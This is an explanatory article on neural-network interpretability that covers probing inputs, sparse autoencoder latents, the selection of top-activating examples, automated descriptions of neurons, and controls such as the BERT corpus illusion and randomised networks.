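# Choosing Inputs to Probe a Neural Network: Real, Optimised and Augmented Examples

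## What is a probing input, and why does the choice matter?

A probing input is an input that a researcher gives to a trained neural network to learn what some part of the network responds to. It may be a photograph, a sentence, or a synthetic image that looks like television static. The researcher records how strongly the part responds, tries other inputs, and forms a guess, such as "this part detects fur". The word "probe" can also mean a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's internal numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews that method.

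The idea of a probing input is older than artificial networks. In the 1950s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents the study of artificial networks as a continuation of that work. An artificial network is in one respect easier to study than a cat's brain, because a researcher can read every number inside it and can repeat a trial exactly or with a single pixel changed.

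### Networks, units and activations

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input into an output. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. In many networks, it passes on zero whenever the sum is negative. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it.

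A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many examples until the outputs are good, and then the weights stay fixed. Because nobody chooses them by hand, there is no record of what any neuron is for.

A *unit* is any part of a network whose response to an input x is a single number, called its *activation* and written s(x). The simplest unit is a neuron. An image network often repeats the same neuron calculation at every position in the picture. The set of repeats is called a channel, and it becomes a unit once the researcher averages over the positions. In a language model, a neuron produces a separate number for each word or piece of a word, so the researcher has to choose which of these numbers to use.

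Take a made-up unit in an image network, with the formula

s = max(0, 3f + 5h − 2a)

Here f is the amount of fur texture in the picture, h is the amount of a fine pixel pattern that no real photograph contains, and a is the amount of water, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Real units depend on thousands of pixels and have no formula this simple. The made-up formula is useful because it shows directly that fur excites the unit, water inhibits it, and the pixel pattern excites it more than fur does. A researcher who cannot see the formula has to work out these effects from probing inputs.

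### Directions and sparse autoencoders

The fur unit responds to one recognisable thing, but many neurons do not. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. As far as they can tell, it is not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns is called *polysemantic*.

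One response is to study *directions* instead of treating individual neurons as the natural parts of a network. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, treated as a single unit. Suppose one neuron's activation is the amount of fur plus the amount of car, and a second neuron's is the amount of car alone. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a measure of fur alone, which no single neuron in the layer provides. The superposition hypothesis, a popular but unproven explanation for such mixing, is that networks store more patterns than they have neurons, so the patterns have to overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each pattern its own.

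A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that finds useful directions automatically. It takes the activations of one layer, a list v, and its encoder turns them into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild v by adding up one fixed direction for each entry of z that is not zero. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

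‖v − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D is the decoder, and the squared term measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The other term adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and the constant λ sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. The decoder's directions form a dictionary, and each item in it is called a *latent*. A latent has one entry in z for each input, so it is also a unit. Many papers call it a feature, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings in this field.

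*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives an example close to the toy unit. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to the boundaries of objects, most strongly when there is fur on one side. A sparse autoencoder appeared to split it into one latent for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same angle. Gorton offers this as an illustration from early work and does not measure how often such splits succeed. Sparse autoencoders also rebuild activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with versions rebuilt from 16 million latents, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

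Latents have nevertheless found practical use. Anthropic experimented with them, alongside other tools, when it investigated the behaviour of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An investigator who uses a latent needs to know what it responds to. The sparse autoencoder provides only a direction and a number, so somebody has to write the label, which will depend on the inputs they looked at.

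### Real, optimised and augmented inputs

Those inputs come from three sources, which differ in how much of the input the researcher leaves unchanged. The network's weights stay frozen in every case.

*Real examples* come unchanged from a dataset. The researcher runs the network over a large collection of photographs or texts, records the unit's activation for each, and studies a selection, most often the top-activating examples, which are the few with the highest activations. Because the researcher selects examples without altering them, features that usually occur together in the world, such as fur and dogs, also usually occur together in the examples.

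*Optimised inputs* are synthetic. A program starts from an arbitrary input, usually random noise, and alters it in small steps that raise the unit's activation. The program can change any pixel, so it can produce combinations that appear in no photograph. Researchers call this search activation maximisation, and they often call the resulting image a feature visualisation.

*Augmented inputs* are usually real examples that a researcher has deliberately changed, for instance by covering the dog's head in a photograph or swapping one word in a sentence. Changing one thing and keeping most of the original leaves few possible explanations for any change in the activation. The category also includes new inputs modelled on real ones, such as a new sentence on the same theme. For these, the researcher keeps the pattern suspected of causing the activation and varies what surrounds it.

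Here is how the made-up fur unit responds to inputs from each source.

| Input | Source | f (fur) | h (pixel pattern) | a (water) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | Real | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Carpet photo | Real | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Result of a free search | Optimised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Result of a search with a penalty on h | Optimised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog photo, fur smoothed | Augmented | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
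| Dog photo, water added | Augmented | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Dogs are common in the photograph dataset and shaggy carpets are rare, so dogs fill the top of the ranking. The carpet ranks a little lower, and a researcher who follows the common practice of viewing the top nine images may never see it. The researcher would then naturally, but wrongly, label the unit a dog detector.

More fur raises the activation, more of the pixel pattern raises it faster, and water only lowers it, so a program that searches freely ends at f = h = 1 with an activation of 8, far higher than any photograph produces. The result looks like noise to a person because the fine pattern obscures the fur. Real networks behave the same way. For example, Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output, though no person would see a pepper in it.

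The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps an optimised input from turning into noise. Suppose the program maximises s − 6h instead of s. Raising h by 1 still adds 5 to s, but the penalty subtracts 6, so the pattern disappears and pure fur remains, with an activation of 3. (A penalty of 4h would have been too weak to remove the noise.) This image shows that the label should be "fur" rather than "dog". But it contains no water, and neither do the dog and carpet photographs, so nobody could learn from them that water matters.

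Edits fill that gap. If we smooth the dog's coat until f = 0.1 but leave its ears, eyes and outline in place, the activation drops from 2.7 to 0.3. The dog is still in the picture, so its presence alone does not explain the high activation. If we instead add water to the original photo, the activation drops to 0.7, although all the fur is still there.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a real counterpart to the toy example, a neuron in InceptionV1. An optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head, which suggested that the neuron responded to dogs. The researchers then generated several images at once, optimising them to differ from one another as well. Some had no eyes and one had curves that ran upward, so fur texture was the better description. The real photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a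 spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. Here photographs helped to correct a mistake that came from an optimised image, the reverse of the toy example, so neither source is always more reliable.

### Three questions about the same unit

"What does this unit respond to?" can mean at least three things, and for the fur unit the answers differ.

Fur together with the pixel pattern activates the unit most, at 8. Optimisation is the natural tool for finding this maximum, since no photograph can score above 3. We may still learn little from the maximum about how the unit ordinarily behaves. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that a function's extreme values do not describe the whole function.

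Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, measured the gap in a network that predicts brain activity from video. Their unit was the network's predicted response for a brain region that responds most strongly to faces. A portrait photograph scored 0.080, while an optimised colour image with recognisable eyes, nose and mouth scored 0.343. Part of the optimised image's score came from a fine artificial texture over the face, much like h in the toy unit. But a greyscale version without the visible texture scored 0.339, so the texture alone can hardly explain the fourfold difference. The comparison uses only one photograph, and other portraits might score higher.

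*What activates it in normal use?* Normal use means the natural distribution, which is the range and frequency of inputs in real data. In normal use, fur activates the toy unit, usually on a dog and occasionally on a carpet. The pixel pattern doesn't, because it never occurs in real data. Answering this question requires real examples, and more than the few that activate the unit most, because a unit's activation is usually far below its maximum.

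Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied an InceptionV1 neuron that detects curved lines at a particular angle. It fired in only 11% of cases across the dataset, and mostly weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and found that strong responses reliably came from images with curves, while weak responses were much more mixed. Weak responses were also so much more common that, by simple count, most of the images that activated the neuron at all contained no obvious curve. But when the researchers weighted each image by how much it activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Anyone describing the neuron's "normal use" therefore still has to choose whether to count every response equally or give strong ones more weight.

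*Which part of an input causes the activation?* This question concerns one input at a time. In the dog photo, fur accounts for the whole activation of 2.7. In the image from the free search, the pixel pattern accounts for 5 of the 8. Real examples alone cannot answer the question, because a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. The same doubt applies to the curve neuron, because many of the photographs that activate it most strongly are of clocks.

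Olah and colleagues argue that optimised images establish a causal link, because everything in such an image is there to raise the activation. In the toy unit, too, the pixel pattern does cause the activation of 8. But a pattern that never appears in photographs cannot explain why any photograph activates the unit. To explain the response to a particular photograph, a researcher needs to alter that photograph and measure the activation again. Zimmermann and colleagues base their test of understanding on this idea. They reason that somebody who knows why a unit responds to a picture should be able to predict how the activation changes when a plain square covers part of the picture.

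New inputs modelled on real ones can serve a similar purpose. For the curve neuron, Cammarata and colleagues drew plain curves and varied their angle and radius. These drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, even though none contained a clock.

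## How are real examples selected?

Researchers found the curve neuron's clocks by ranking the images in one dataset and looking at the top of the ranking. Another dataset, or a lower part of the same ranking, would have given them different images to explain.

### From a corpus to a page of examples

The researcher first chooses a collection of photographs or texts, called a corpus, which is often the network's training data or something similar. A program then sorts every position in the corpus by the unit's activation. A position is a patch in a picture or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

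In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) followed these steps with a network that identifies aircraft. The network's last stage divides each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, giving 49 activations per latent. For each latent, Sharma kept the 50 patches with the highest activations in the test photographs and saved each patch with its full photograph, so a reader can see where the response came from and what was around it. One latent's patches mostly contained rear landing gear, but some came from the engine area, and the aircraft was always a Boeing 737. Someone who looked at only a few patches could easily have missed the engines.

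For text, the program cuts out a window around the token with the highest activation. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, the window covers ten tokens on either side of this peak, and the program skips overlapping peaks so that the same passage doesn't appear twice. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes these selection steps in detail. Copies elsewhere in the corpus need a separate check, because a page copied across hundreds of websites could fill the whole list. Finally, the program highlights the activating tokens for the reader.

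Cropping an example can remove the text that caused the response. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used windows of 32 tokens and expected poor descriptions of latents that depend on longer passages. Feeding a cropped window back into the model can also produce different activations if the window lacks the special marker that normally begins a text. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, fed in windows from Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their examples. The median correlation between the new and stored activations was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it.

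The corpus also determines which units can have examples. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2 through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded about 131,000 sparse autoencoder latents per layer. When they split the text into 256-token pieces, 15% of the latents never fired. With 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the autoencoder, only 5% never fired, perhaps because some latents need more preceding text than a short piece provides. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired, even with 256-token pieces. A latent that never fires on one corpus may therefore respond to text that the corpus lacks.

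*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of latents from the small language model Pythia-160M, 258 fired at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia. Requiring a minimum number of examples excludes more latents. In a larger model, Apertus-8B, the researchers could test 51% fewer latents when they required exactly ten examples for each. A unit that fires on several corpora can also seem to detect something different in each, as other researchers found with the language model BERT.

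### Which part of the ranking to look at

Suppose 1,000 photographs activate the made-up fur unit. Of these, 100 contain dogs and have an activation of 2.7, 20 contain shaggy carpets and have an activation of 2.4, and the other 880 contain only a trace of fur and have an activation of 0.3. If a researcher has time to look at 20 photographs, the selection rule determines how many of each kind they will see on average.

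| Selection rule | Dogs | Carpets | Traces of fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Five from each quartile | 2 | 0.4 | 17.6 |
| Importance-weighted | 9.3 | 1.6 | 9.1 |

The top 20 show only the strongest responses, so the carpets stay hidden, as before.

For quartile sampling, the program sorts all the activating examples, splits them into four equal groups (some researchers use ten, called deciles) and draws from each. The sample shows the unit's ordinary behaviour, which here is a faint response to a little fur. Because the groups are equal in size, the result on average matches a plain random draw, but quartile sampling guarantees examples from all four groups.

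Under importance weighting, an example's chance of selection is proportional to its activation, so each dog photograph is nine times as likely to appear as a photograph with a trace of fur. The researchers who studied the curve neuron weighted its images this way. SAEBench uses both the top examples and an importance-weighted sample, which it draws after removing the highest activations. For some latents, this leaves no examples to sample. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows SAEBench, discards these latents, so its scores exclude units that fire in only a few places.

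None of these rules shows where a unit fails to respond. "Animals" is a fair description of a hundred dog photographs, but a frog photograph that doesn't activate the unit would show that the description is too broad. Random inactive examples catch only the larger errors. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of a corpus, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so a random inactive excerpt usually has little in common with the active ones. For example, a latent might fire on the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river. Random excerpts rarely contain "bank", so the description "the word bank" would pass a test that uses them. A harder test uses inactive excerpts on which a similar latent fires, such as one for financial banks. The program can find similar latents by comparing their decoder directions.

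The inputs with the lowest activations can show what inhibits a unit if its activation can go below zero. The fur unit's cannot, so a lake and an empty sky both score 0. If the researcher reads the sum before the formula replaces negative values with zero, the lake scores −2 and the sky still scores 0. Latents in most sparse autoencoders also cannot go below zero, and so many inputs tie at zero that the choice of lowest-ranked examples is arbitrary. For a video model, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) instead compares each latent's average activation around the moment an object changes state with its average in the rest of the clip. Latents that drop around that moment become candidates for manual review, as do those that rise.

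### Descriptions written by a language model

Nobody can read examples for a hundred thousand latents, so researchers have a language model read them instead. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

Such a pipeline has two stages. First, a language model reads selected examples, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Then a second model, or the same one in a fresh session, receives only the description and predicts the unit's response to other examples. These must be held out from the first model, because otherwise a description that merely listed the words in the selected examples would score well.

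The prediction can take several forms. In *simulation*, the scoring model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. In *detection*, it decides whether a whole excerpt activates the unit. In *fuzzing*, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. Other researchers have a model write new text that fits the description and measure whether the unit responds. OpenAI used simulation, and just over 1,000 of the neurons it tested, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with an open model would cost $588 by detection and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time, which explains why later work favours detection and fuzzing.

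Testing for a common pattern does not require a description. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, mixes four windows that activate a latent with one intruder and measures how often a judge finds the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The test runs separately in each decile of activation, so a latent whose pattern holds only at the highest activations cannot score well in every decile.

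Paulo and colleagues used such a pipeline to compare selection rules on more than 500 latents. They showed the describing model 40 examples per latent, taken from the top, at random or from quantiles. They then tested each description on 100 active excerpts, ten from every decile, and 100 inactive ones. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for descriptions based on top examples, 0.76 for random examples and 0.77 for quantiles. Guessing gives about 0.5. The median detection score was 0.72 for top examples and 0.74 for both of the others. These gaps are small compared with the differences between latents. With top examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.64 to 0.83. On a test that requires less computation and measures how similar the description is to each excerpt, top examples scored slightly higher than the others.

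The averages hide large effects in both directions. From the top examples of one latent, the model wrote a description of buffers, things that separate or protect. A broader sample showed that the latent also fired on "buff" and on the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the top examples were clearly about food. Given the broader sample, the model wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54. In general, descriptions based on top examples were better at rejecting inactive excerpts but worse at recognising weak activations, a weakness that a test using only top examples would have missed.

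### Selection in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one rule for selecting real examples. *ScopeSAE* (2026) still uses only top-activating contexts, from which GPT-4o describes and scores each latent. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) test their descriptions on held-out windows. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) has the fullest selection table of the four papers. It takes the examples for explaining and testing from separate sets of articles, and each set has about 500,000 tokens.

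| Study | Examples for writing the description | Examples for testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan | Up to 10 top; 5 from each quartile | Up to 50 active, across quartiles; 50 random inactive; up to 50 inactive on which a similar latent fires |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | 10 top; 5 importance-weighted | 2 top; 10 importance-weighted; 2 random |
| *Shaped SAEs* | 12 activating | 8 activating; 8 top windows of other latents |
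| *ScopeSAE* | Top only | No separate set |

The mix of test examples changes what a score means. *SAEBench* specifies ten random windows, two top windows and two importance-weighted windows, and measures plain accuracy. Since random windows are nearly always inactive, a scorer that never predicted an activation would be right about 71% of the time. With the mix in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a scorer that always predicted an activation would be right about 86% of the time. *Shaped SAEs* uses balanced accuracy, which averages the results for active and inactive windows, so both strategies would score 50%.

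Descriptions score much lower when the inactive examples are harder. Delisle and Tan measured the chance that the scoring model would rank an active excerpt above an inactive one. For randomly chosen latents in ordinary sparse autoencoders, with Qwen writing the descriptions and Mistral testing them, this chance averaged 0.79 across eight models when the inactive excerpts were random. It fell to 0.68 when the inactive excerpts were ones that a similar latent fired on. Many descriptions seem to capture the general topic of a latent but miss what distinguishes it from its neighbours.

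A carelessly written program can even reveal the answers. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2, Chen found that inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. A rule that ignored the description and used only the number of marks in the inactive excerpts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the language models that read the descriptions. When Chen equalised the marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the score of the one original scoring model that Chen could rerun hardly changed. That model had apparently not been using the difference in marks, so the flaw does not show that published comparisons are wrong, but it does make a high score on such a test poor evidence for a description. Chen also recommends cutting windows at random offsets, because 91% of the stored active windows had their peak on the middle token.

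Scores also depend on which examples happen to be drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the pipeline with different random draws of examples and with different corpora. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as often as expected by chance. Average detection scores, by contrast, stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora, consistent with Paulo and colleagues' finding that the choice of corpus hardly affects the median. An average over hundreds of latents can therefore be reliable even when individual scores are not. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, but it takes little extra work to follow their recommendation of repeating the draw and reporting the corpus, the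 number of examples and the selection rule.

### The cost of a new unit

One pass over a corpus is enough to find examples for every unit in a network, because the network computes all its activations anyway. OpenAI needed 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens to cover the 307,200 neurons it studied.

Storing every activation is harder because one layer of Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, 10 million tokens take up about 72 gigabytes per layer, and the model has 42 layers. If the program keeps only the selected examples for each unit, a researcher who later wants to study a new direction has to run the corpus again, because the saved lists may not include the best examples for that direction. Suppose one input gives two neurons an activation of 6 each, while the inputs in their top lists give 10 on one neuron and 0 on the other. The first input appears in neither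 list, but it is the best example for the sum of the two neurons, because its activations add up to 12 and those of the listed inputs add up to 10. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 such pairs, and researchers will rank inputs for few of them.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas summarises a whole layer, so no units have to be chosen in advance. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. This gave a million lists of numbers, which they arranged on a flat map using a standard algorithm that places similar lists close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell and generated an optimised image to represent each average. The viewer sees these synthetic images, but the real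 photographs determine what is on the map.

The map of one middle layer has animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs, bare ground and water further down. A map like this can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for. In a map comparing grey whales with great white sharks, one cell seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. The researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the edited image as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network made the intended mistake about 40% of the time.

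The atlas depends on some arbitrary settings. A different layout algorithm can rearrange it, and a badly chosen grid can hide an important pattern by averaging. The sample matters more, because the atlas has no cell for anything the photographs did not contain. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often sufficient, but a larger sample from the same source cannot correct a bias in that source. For example, the people in their atlas have a uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects the photographs in ImageNet.

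## When do top-activating real examples mislead?

A list of top-activating examples depends on its corpus, just as an activation atlas does. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration. It examined single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that what a neuron seemed to respond to changed with the corpus.

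### One neuron with three apparent meanings

BERT turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of particular songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, a character took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one corpus would have found a convincing pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

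To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators groups of ten sentences. Each group was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a direction with random weights, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each group. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
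|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top-activating lists were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's list is not evidence that the neuron is special. The patterns also changed between corpora, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

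### Why almost any direction has tidy examples

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its 768 BERT activations, so the top sentences from different corpora come from different regions of BERT's activation space.

The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, which places them in clusters. A made-up layer of two neurons shows the effect. Take a direction with the arbitrary weights 0.8 and 0.6:

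| Cluster | Corpus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Activation of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | Quora | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Questions about maths | Quora | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Battles | Wikipedia | 4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Census figures | Wikipedia | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |

The top Quora examples are all about songs, and the top Wikipedia examples are all about battles. If we swap the two weights, the lists switch to maths and census figures. Some cluster always lies furthest along a direction, so its members fill the top of the list.

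The researchers tested this by measuring how close a direction's top sentences were to one another, and how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions in which annotators had seen a pattern (a score of 0.026) than for the others (0.010). Both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top lists, but such unusual sentences are not the main cause of the illusion, because it remained after the researchers removed the furthest 10%.

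The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

BERT's directions may still be meaningful. The researchers distinguish three ways a model could represent a concept such as mathematics, and a list of top examples can look the same in all three. If mathematics is a *global* concept, moving along some direction leads to more mathematical sentences from any starting point. If it is a *dataset-level* concept, this works only in the region that one corpus occupies. If it is a *local* concept, mathematical sentences form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

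Evidence for global concepts came from the whole range of activations. The researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Depending on the corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs had such a trend, but only 1.9% had it in all four corpora. That share is small, but by chance only 1.7% of pairs would have a steady trend in a single corpus, and almost none would have one in all four.

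Their remedy is to test an interpretation on several corpora. Using a single mixed corpus takes less work. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this when they studied neurons that help GPT-2 predict a particular next word. They took prompts from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing, and each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked came from at least two sources. They also expected these neurons to behave more consistently than most, because each has a fixed effect on the output. But they acknowledge that one kind of text could still fill a neuron's top list if only that kind produced its highest activations. Ranking each source separately avoids this, and quantile sampling reduces the influence of a cluster among the highest activations.

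When the lists disagree, the researcher can't tell from either step whether the unit is polysemantic, follows a broader rule that covers all the lists, or is a direction with no consistent meaning. Even when the lists from four corpora agree, a fifth corpus could produce a different one.

### Do sparse autoencoder latents have the same problem?

A sparse autoencoder is trained to find useful directions, so its latents might have more consistent meanings than BERT's neurons did. The evidence for this is mixed and mostly indirect.

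Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for sparse autoencoder latents in Google's Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They selected latents on one set of reading-comprehension questions, where the best were right about 80% of the time, and tested them on other datasets. Several did well on simple equations and a few did well on another set of reading questions, but they did badly on yes/no questions. In one layer, other latents worked well on the datasets where the selected ones had failed. So the autoencoder contained useful latents for each dataset, but the selected latents were partly specific to the dataset used to choose them. Ordinary classifiers trained on the model's activations also transferred unevenly, which suggests that sparse autoencoders are not the only cause.

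Top examples were more consistent across datasets for one latent in Llama 3.1 8B, which responds to signs that an answer contains claims its source does not support. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the latent's top examples fitted this description both in a dataset built for the task and in the autoencoder's training corpus. We can't judge how typical this is from a single latent that was chosen for its usefulness.

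The corpus can also affect which latents an autoencoder learns. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the small model Pythia-70M, using text from one of two large corpora, the Pile or Dolma. Autoencoders trained on different corpora agreed less than those trained on the same one, by about 0.1 to 0.2 on the paper's measures of consistency.

These studies did not repeat the BERT annotation experiment, so they don't show how often a latent's apparent meaning changes with the corpus. But it clearly can change in models much larger than BERT, so researchers who have used a single corpus should claim their results only for that corpus.

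### Comparing with something random

The random directions in the BERT study served as a control, showing how often tidy lists appear when there is no reason to expect a meaning. But a random direction in a trained network still depends on what the network has learned, so researchers have to randomise the network itself to find out how much of the tidiness comes from learning.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models, had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model,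 while the gap between them was wider for the smallest.

A network that has learned nothing can still produce latents that are easy to describe. An untrained language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and its random layers process that list in the same way every time. The word "the" therefore produces a recognisable pattern of activations wherever it appears. A sparse autoencoder can assign a latent to this pattern, and all the top examples will have "the" highlighted. The label "the word *the*" would be correct and score well. Heap and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each token a new random list at every occurrence, and the scores fell to near chance.

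The latents differed in a way that the scores did not capture. In the trained models, some latents in the later layers had activations spread over many tokens, as we would expect of more abstract patterns. In the randomised models, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest measuring this spread as well as the scores, although they consider it only a rough indicator of abstraction.

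A different control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B and described each latent from up to 15 of its top-activating passages. The descriptions predicted activations with an average accuracy of 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.88 for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points.

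That comparison is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which a direction can reach with a random part of length 0.8 and a learned part of length 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was also free to learn. With the encoder instead frozen at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Trained autoencoders clearly do better on this stricter test, but those 30% still had descriptions that worked fairly well, even though their firing patterns were essentially random.

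*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the two controls measure different things. A randomised network shows how much of a score comes from the text and the network's design, while a randomised autoencoder shows how much a layer yields without a trained dictionary. With either control, the same pipeline should describe and score the real and random units, and a human judge should not know which is which. Only the difference between their scores counts in favour of the real units.

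The difference would be an average, so whatever its size, it would not show whether a particular latent is meaningful or empty. For a single latent, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They ask for tests on unseen examples, including hard examples that do not activate the latent.

### Properties that occur together

Controls and extra corpora do not help when two properties always appear together. Suppose every furry thing in a photograph collection is a dog and every dog is furry. Then "fur" and "dog" are equally good descriptions of any unit that responds to either one. They also score equally well on held-out photographs, because those contain no other furry things and no hairless dogs either.

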